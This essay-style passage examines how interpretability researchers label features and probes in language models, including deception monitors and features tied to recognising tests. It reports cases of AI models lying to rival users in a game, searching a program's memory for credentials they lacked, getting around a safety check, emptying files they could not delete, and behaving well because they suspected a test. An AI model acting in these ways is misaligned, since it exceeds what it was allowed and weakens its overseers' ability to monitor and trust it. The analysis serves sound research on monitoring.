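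Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe might predict locations well even if the model had no map. Suppose a model had one feature for "in France" and another for "in Poland". A probe could learn to answer 46 degrees north for French places and 52 for Polish ones. It would be roughly right about every town in either country, but the latitudes would be stored only in the probe. They therefore trained probes with whole countries left out. The errors roughly doubled but were still much smaller than chance, and the probes put the held-out places in roughly the right relative position but not the right location. They considered this weak evidence that the model had learned the geography itself.

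They also changed the activation of a single neuron that tracked dates while a smaller Llama-2 model completed a sentence saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19". The change altered the next token in all three cases. This shows that the neuron affects the model's output, but because that output was the digits of a year, the neuron could represent either when the work appeared or merely which digits tend to follow its name. Asking whether the author could have owned a television might separate these readings, because the answer depends on the date but does not contain it.

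Barenholtz ran the same kind of probe on static vectors, which record only which words and names occur together. GloVe has one vector for each word, so a place's vector is the average of the vectors for the words in its name. Wikipedia2Vec also has a vector for each Wikipedia article, based on the words around links to that article, so places that share a name get different vectors. The table compares both with Llama-2-7B and a smaller language model, Pythia-2.8B, on places and people that have article vectors.

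| Source of the vectors | R² for latitude | R² for longitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over the name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Measured by R², the article vectors do about as well as Pythia on coordinates and almost as well as Llama-2 on years. They have an advantage because the right place or person is already identified and both data sets draw on Wikipedia. Still, they show how much of a map one can recover from word associations alone. Barenholtz found that the names of eastern places have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred".

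A probe can also get a high R² without locating places within their countries. Putting every place at the average position of its country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, predicted latitude correlated only weakly with true latitude for Llama-2 (0.35) and hardly at all for GloVe (0.06). When Barenholtz held out whole continents instead of countries, all the probes did worse than guessing the average. This is compatible with Gurnee and Tegmark's findings, because R² penalizes a probe that puts a held-out region in the right relative position but the wrong location.

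For countries and centuries, the probes do not distinguish a map of the world from a record of how people write about it. The order of places within countries slightly supports something beyond fixed word associations, though Barenholtz notes that this could be a richer set of associations. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains why the two readings are hard to separate. How often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between the places, and the same holds for words for times. A model that learned only which words go together would therefore end up with something like a map and a timeline.

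None of this counts against the worldly reading by itself. S gets its information about the cat through the retinal pattern, and nobody concludes from this that S cannot represent the cat. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, word statistics are how information about places reaches the model. A sharper test would use two towns that are far apart but that writers often mention together, perhaps because of a shared history. If the model's vectors for the towns were close together, that would be evidence that the vectors track word statistics rather than geography, and if the vectors were far apart, the reverse.

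Such a test could not separate the geography from what people believe about it. Suppose that nearly every text gives the wrong location for a remote island. A model trained on those texts would presumably have a vector that fits the wrong location. The vector is wrong if it represents where the island is, but accurate if it represents where texts say the island is. Both readings predict the same activations, so measuring more activations would not help.

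## What a worldly label allows one to infer

Often nobody needs to know whether a model's vector represents where an island is or where texts wrongly say it is. A researcher who wants to explain why the model wrote a certain longitude can use either label, but a captain who steers by the answer cares only where the island is. Researchers use feature labels to describe a step in the model's computation, to predict what the model will write, and to monitor it for some fact. The choice of label matters differently for each use.

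### Explaining a step, predicting text, monitoring a fact

Someone tracing how a model computes its next token wants to know which differences in the input change a feature's activation, and what later layers do with the result. This purpose usually favours a proximal content, as it did for zero-crossings. A feature that fires on "lied" and "tricked" whether or not anyone deceives anyone is easier to follow through the network when labelled "words for deception". The exceptions are steps whose rule is about something other than tokens. The rule for legal moves in Othello concerns the board, so "White has a disc on d4" describes the network's step more simply than a list of moves would. Either kind of label needs evidence of what activates the feature in varied text and of its use by later layers.

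To predict what the model will write, one needs to know what the feature does to the output. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) explains that researchers checked the company's labels for Claude 3 Sonnet by turning features up and down. Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature made the model talk about the bridge. A label that names a topic is enough for this prediction, which is the same whether the feature represents the bridge or texts about it.

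But a label based on what activates a feature can suggest the wrong prediction. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report that accompanied the model, describes an early version that lacked the credentials to submit a code change and searched a running program's memory for them. Researchers then changed the activation of a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". Amplifying it made the model refuse to go on, although the label might suggest that risky behaviour would increase. Inhibiting it also reduced the searching, because the model tried ordinary methods instead. In other cases, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, but strong amplification made it rarer. Anthropic suggests that the feature encodes both the risky action and a negative attitude toward it. A label used for prediction therefore needs to be tested at several strengths, on the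 kind of prompt the prediction is about.

An engineer who monitors a model for deception wants to know whether it is deceiving someone, so a distal content suits her purpose. Assigning that content also requires the most evidence. Someone has to find out, without relying on the feature, when the model was deceiving, and the cases must include some in which the usual signs of deception were missing or misleading.

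Anthropic monitored the training of Mythos Preview with features for concepts such as deception and distress. The researchers flagged transcripts in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1 percent relative to a reference set. Another Claude model sorted these transcripts into clusters, and the researchers dropped any cluster in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. For the deception feature, such activations fit the label "text about deception", but they didn't help someone looking for deception by the model.

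*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks whether a vector's content depends on its relation to inputs, outputs, training examples or other vehicles. Egan can answer that the relevant relation depends on the task, and that it is mainly the relation to inputs and other vehicles for explaining a step, to outputs for predicting text, and to the world for monitoring. A realist will say that at most one of these answers describes what the vector represents, and that the others describe what it is useful for.

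### Error rates depend on the label

A false alarm is an activation on an input that the label does not fit, and a miss is a failure to activate on an input that it does fit. Neither rate can be calculated until someone chooses a label. In the invented sample of 1,000 passages, if the feature's label is "words for deception", it misses 5 percent of the passages that fit the label and gives false alarms on 0.3 percent of the others. If its label is "someone deceives", it misses 33 percent and gives false alarms on 4 percent.

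*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much can depend on this. In a game, a model's instructions state a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained a linear probe to read the bit from the model's activations, using only conversations with allies. In those conversations the true bit always matches the answer the game prescribes, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other, but in conversations with rivals the two are always opposite.

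Jayabahu scores probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of 1 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case of 0. Random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.7 to two rival conversations in which the bit is 1, and 0.5 and 0.9 to two in which it is 0. The case of 1 scores higher in one of the four possible pairings, so the probe's AUROC for the true bit is 0.25. The prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the bit is 0, so the AUROC for the prescribed answer is always one minus the AUROC for the true bit, which here is 0.75.

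Jayabahu rewarded a version of Gemma-2-9B for lying to rivals until it lied to every rival in the test. The probe's AUROC for the true bit was then 0.006 in conversations with rivals. A second probe, which Jayabahu trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, recovered the bit perfectly from the same activations. Someone who had settled on the label "truth" and saw only the first result might have concluded that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples and may have read a stored copy of the bit from the instructions. Jayabahu does not claim that the model used what this probe found.

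*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, shows that a detector's threshold matters as well as its label. Its probes read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed records of Gemini agents' actions. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 percent of the records that contained falsification, but at 1 percent it caught only 18.9 percent. A detector for a broader label, which also covered concealment and equivocation, caught 35.9 percent at the 2 percent setting.

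These false alarms are counted per turn, but an engineer may care about whole records. At the 2 percent setting, a monitor that flagged a record whenever any turn set off the probe would flag about 18 percent of neutral records, if each had ten turns and false alarms were independent. The probe's label also could not be "this model is deceiving", since GLM-4.7-Flash was only reading about what other agents had done, so "the record shows falsification" fits better.

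### Whether a label carries over to new inputs

Since a distal gloss depends on the normal environment as well as on the theorist's purpose, Egan's view implies that researchers can justify a worldly label only for a particular purpose and range of inputs. Suppose a dictionary publisher starts using the model with the deception feature. Of every 1,000 passages the model processes, 400 contain words for deception, and someone deceives someone in only 10 of these. If the feature still fires on 95 percent of passages with such words, it fires on 380, and "someone deceives" is right for about 10 of them. The label's precision falls from 61 percent to 2.5 percent, though nothing inside the model has changed.

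Real probes can fail in a similar way. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports that probes for deception in Google's Gemma 3 models have an AUROC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but do much worse on other kinds of text. After training on a wider range of styles, probes reached about 0.98 on styles they had not been trained on. So the benchmark scores did not reveal the earlier probes' weakness, and fixing it took new examples.

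Jayabahu gives a sharper example. One probe was trained on a set of instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, and another on a different set. Under the first set, both probes identified the bit perfectly in new conversations with allies. In the same conversations with rivals, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986.

A realist might object that this is ordinary caution about evidence and has nothing to do with Egan. If the feature represents deceiving, it still does so at the dictionary publisher, where it is usually wrong. Likewise, S still represents cats even in a barn full of rats. On this view, the label still applies to new inputs even when the error rate changes.

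The objection is right that everyone needs new evidence before relying on a monitor in a new setting. Egan's view is distinctive in that a label can stop being justified without ever having been false. This raises the question of where one environment ends and another begins. When a shadow at dusk causes Visua's state, the state is an error, but on Twin Earth, where shadows normally cause it, *edge* is the wrong content. Egan does not say how common such exceptions must be before a theorist should change the content instead of counting them as errors. The question is pressing for language models because a dictionary publisher, a court and a novelist may all use the same model on the same day.

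Suppose that the monitor raises hundreds of alarms in the publisher's first week. A realist would look for the fact that fixes the content, perhaps by asking which of the feature's effects training had favoured. If training had favoured deceiving, she would keep the label "someone deceives" and report a higher error rate. If it had favoured words for deception, she would withdraw the label everywhere, including from earlier reports. Egan could use "words for deception" for the publisher and keep "someone deceives" for customers who had found it useful.

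Dennett would first ask whether the evidence supports the two labels equally well. It does not, since dictionary entries favour one of them, just as conversations with rivals favour one of Jayabahu's two labels. He would stop looking only when no possible evidence could favour either label, as may be true of the misplaced island.

The realist's research would be most valuable if it could predict how a feature will behave on inputs that nobody can test in advance, such as a rare and serious attempt at deception. But knowing what a feature is for does not tell us how often it fails. Even if training favoured the feature because it tracked deceiving, the feature might have tracked deceiving only in the kinds of text common in training. All three would therefore want to test the monitor on the publisher's texts before trusting it.

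### The missing capacity

Marr began with an obvious capacity, people's ability to see what is where, and then asked which structures make it possible. Interpretability researchers often work in the opposite direction. They use an autoencoder to extract millions of features, label them, and ask only afterwards, if at all, what capacity a labelled feature helps to explain.

On Egan's account this is a problem for the label, because a gloss is mainly meant to connect a mechanism with a capacity. Everyone agrees that language models can predict the next token, but this capacity is so general that it gives little reason to prefer one label over another, except to prefer labels that refer to text. More specific capacities, such as making legal moves in Othello or naming the capitals of countries, are more helpful because researchers can state what counts as success before looking inside the model.

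Monitoring also has a standard, but the engineer sets it. If the deception feature fires on a dictionary entry, her monitor gives a false alarm, but the model may have made no mistake and may go on to complete the entry correctly. Similarly, smoke from burnt toast can set off a fire alarm, though the smoke does not misrepresent anything. A feature with a high rate of false alarms is therefore a poor instrument for the engineer, but the false alarms do not show that the model often misrepresents the world.

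Researchers could often supply the missing capacity. Those who ask whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, for example, could start with its ability to tell records of real use from synthetic imitations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results on this ability from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In paired comparisons, Opus 5 identified the real record 95 percent of the time, and the older Claude Opus 4.7 did so 72 percent of the time. If inhibiting a feature lowered this accuracy more than inhibiting other features did, researchers would have good reason to connect the feature with recognizing tests.

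### A safety conclusion that rests on named features

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) reports that the company examined the model's internal states before releasing it. As training went on, the model wrote more and more often that it was probably being tested, and when it did, it rarely behaved badly. If it behaved well because it noticed the tests, the results would make it look safer than it was.

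The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and compared each feature's average activation in an early version of the model and the final one. On invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, feature 462,980 increased the most. It activates strongly on false statements and made-up terms, and it makes the tokens "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely in the output. Software wrote most of the labels, but a person replaced this feature's automatic label with "fake or suspicious content". Three other features that increased were labelled "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".

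Anthropic then inhibited these four features and ten other directions in the model's vectors that seemed related to recognizing tests. In 100 scenarios without inhibition, the model said it might be in a test over 80 percent of the time and never misbehaved. Each of the 14 inhibitions made these remarks less common. Some also led to misbehaviour, in at most 8 to 9 percent of scenarios. Inhibiting ten random features reduced the remarks less and produced no misbehaviour. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4, with nothing inhibited, misbehaved in about 11 percent. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explains some, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models on certain evaluations.

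Anthropic qualifies this by noting that it chose the strength of the inhibition by trial and error and that, in one case, inhibition may simply have made the model reason worse. In 1,000 responses from the early version, the four features only weakly predicted which responses were bad among those that did not mention a test. Anthropic also found no features related to deception or secrecy among those that had changed, but calls these experiments "far from airtight".

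Inferring awareness of being tested from the label "fake or suspicious content" needs separate evidence. These imaginary cases show that three labels for the feature would differ in which cases they count as errors.

| What happens | "The content looks fake" | "This is a test" | "The model takes this for a test" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature fires when a customer asks about a real scam email, and the model treats the request as real | No error | False alarm | False alarm |
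| The feature fires on a clumsy test that the model treats as real | No error | No error | False alarm |
| The feature fires on a real request so odd that the model takes it for a test | No error | False alarm | No error |
| The feature does not fire on a realistic test that the model recognizes | No error | Miss | Miss |

The choice of label affects what one should conclude about safety. If the feature reflects the model's awareness of being tested, the model may behave worse in ordinary use, where it has less reason to suspect a test. If the feature instead makes the model wary of anything suspicious, inhibiting it removes a wariness that the model would also have had in ordinary use, and the original results would not overstate the model's safety for this reason.

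One of Anthropic's examples fits both readings. The unaltered model refused to train another system on private user data, and in the published excerpt it cited the warning on the data, not the possibility of a test. With the feature inhibited, it used the data, even though it wrote that this violated the policy. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic making a similar suggestion about a later model, that considering whether it is in a test may simply be part of how it recognizes misuse. He thinks this should not be hard to check. One could inhibit the feature during realistic attempts at misuse that give no hint of a test. If the model then cooperated more often, that would favour the wariness reading.

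The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 depends less on the label, because 9 percent is below 11 percent whatever the feature represents. But the comparison would set a limit on how badly the model behaves when it does not suspect a test only if the inhibitions had removed all of its awareness of being tested, and Anthropic does not claim that they did.

### What a careful label would state

A short label such as "fake or suspicious content" leaves out most of what a reader needs to use it. A careful label would have at least four parts, and Anthropic's report contains enough information to fill them in for this feature.

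| Part of the label | For feature 462,980 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out how far awareness of being tested explains the model's good behaviour |
| Inputs tested | Passages from a public collection of text, invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, and simulated conversations in automated audits |
| What activates the feature | False statements, made-up terms and many parts of the invented scenarios |
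| Assumed link to the world | When the feature is active in a scenario, the model is treating the scenario as a test |

When a feature is labelled with a belief or desire, its firing does not by itself show that the model has that belief or desire. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes features for "policy violation" that fired while the model planned to get around a safety check. Anthropic says these features tracked the evasion but not any belief that evasion was wrong. Elsewhere in the report, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired when the model could not delete some files and emptied them instead. Here Anthropic says the model internally represented the restriction it was ignoring as a moral one, which is a much stronger claim than that the feature was active.

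The system card for Claude Opus 5 is more careful. It uses software that turns a model's activations into short written descriptions. When the model wrote notes for its own later sessions, these descriptions mentioned "self-preservation", but Anthropic points out that they did so in the third person, as one might describe a document, and did not express a wish to survive.

The assumed link can also fail while the other three parts of the label remain true. The UK AI Security Institute used new methods to make its tests of Claude Opus 5 more realistic, and says these methods are the main reason the model mentioned possible testing in only 9.8 percent of one set of runs. Such tests may contain little that looks fake, so a feature like 462,980 could stay inactive throughout even if the model recognized every one as a test.
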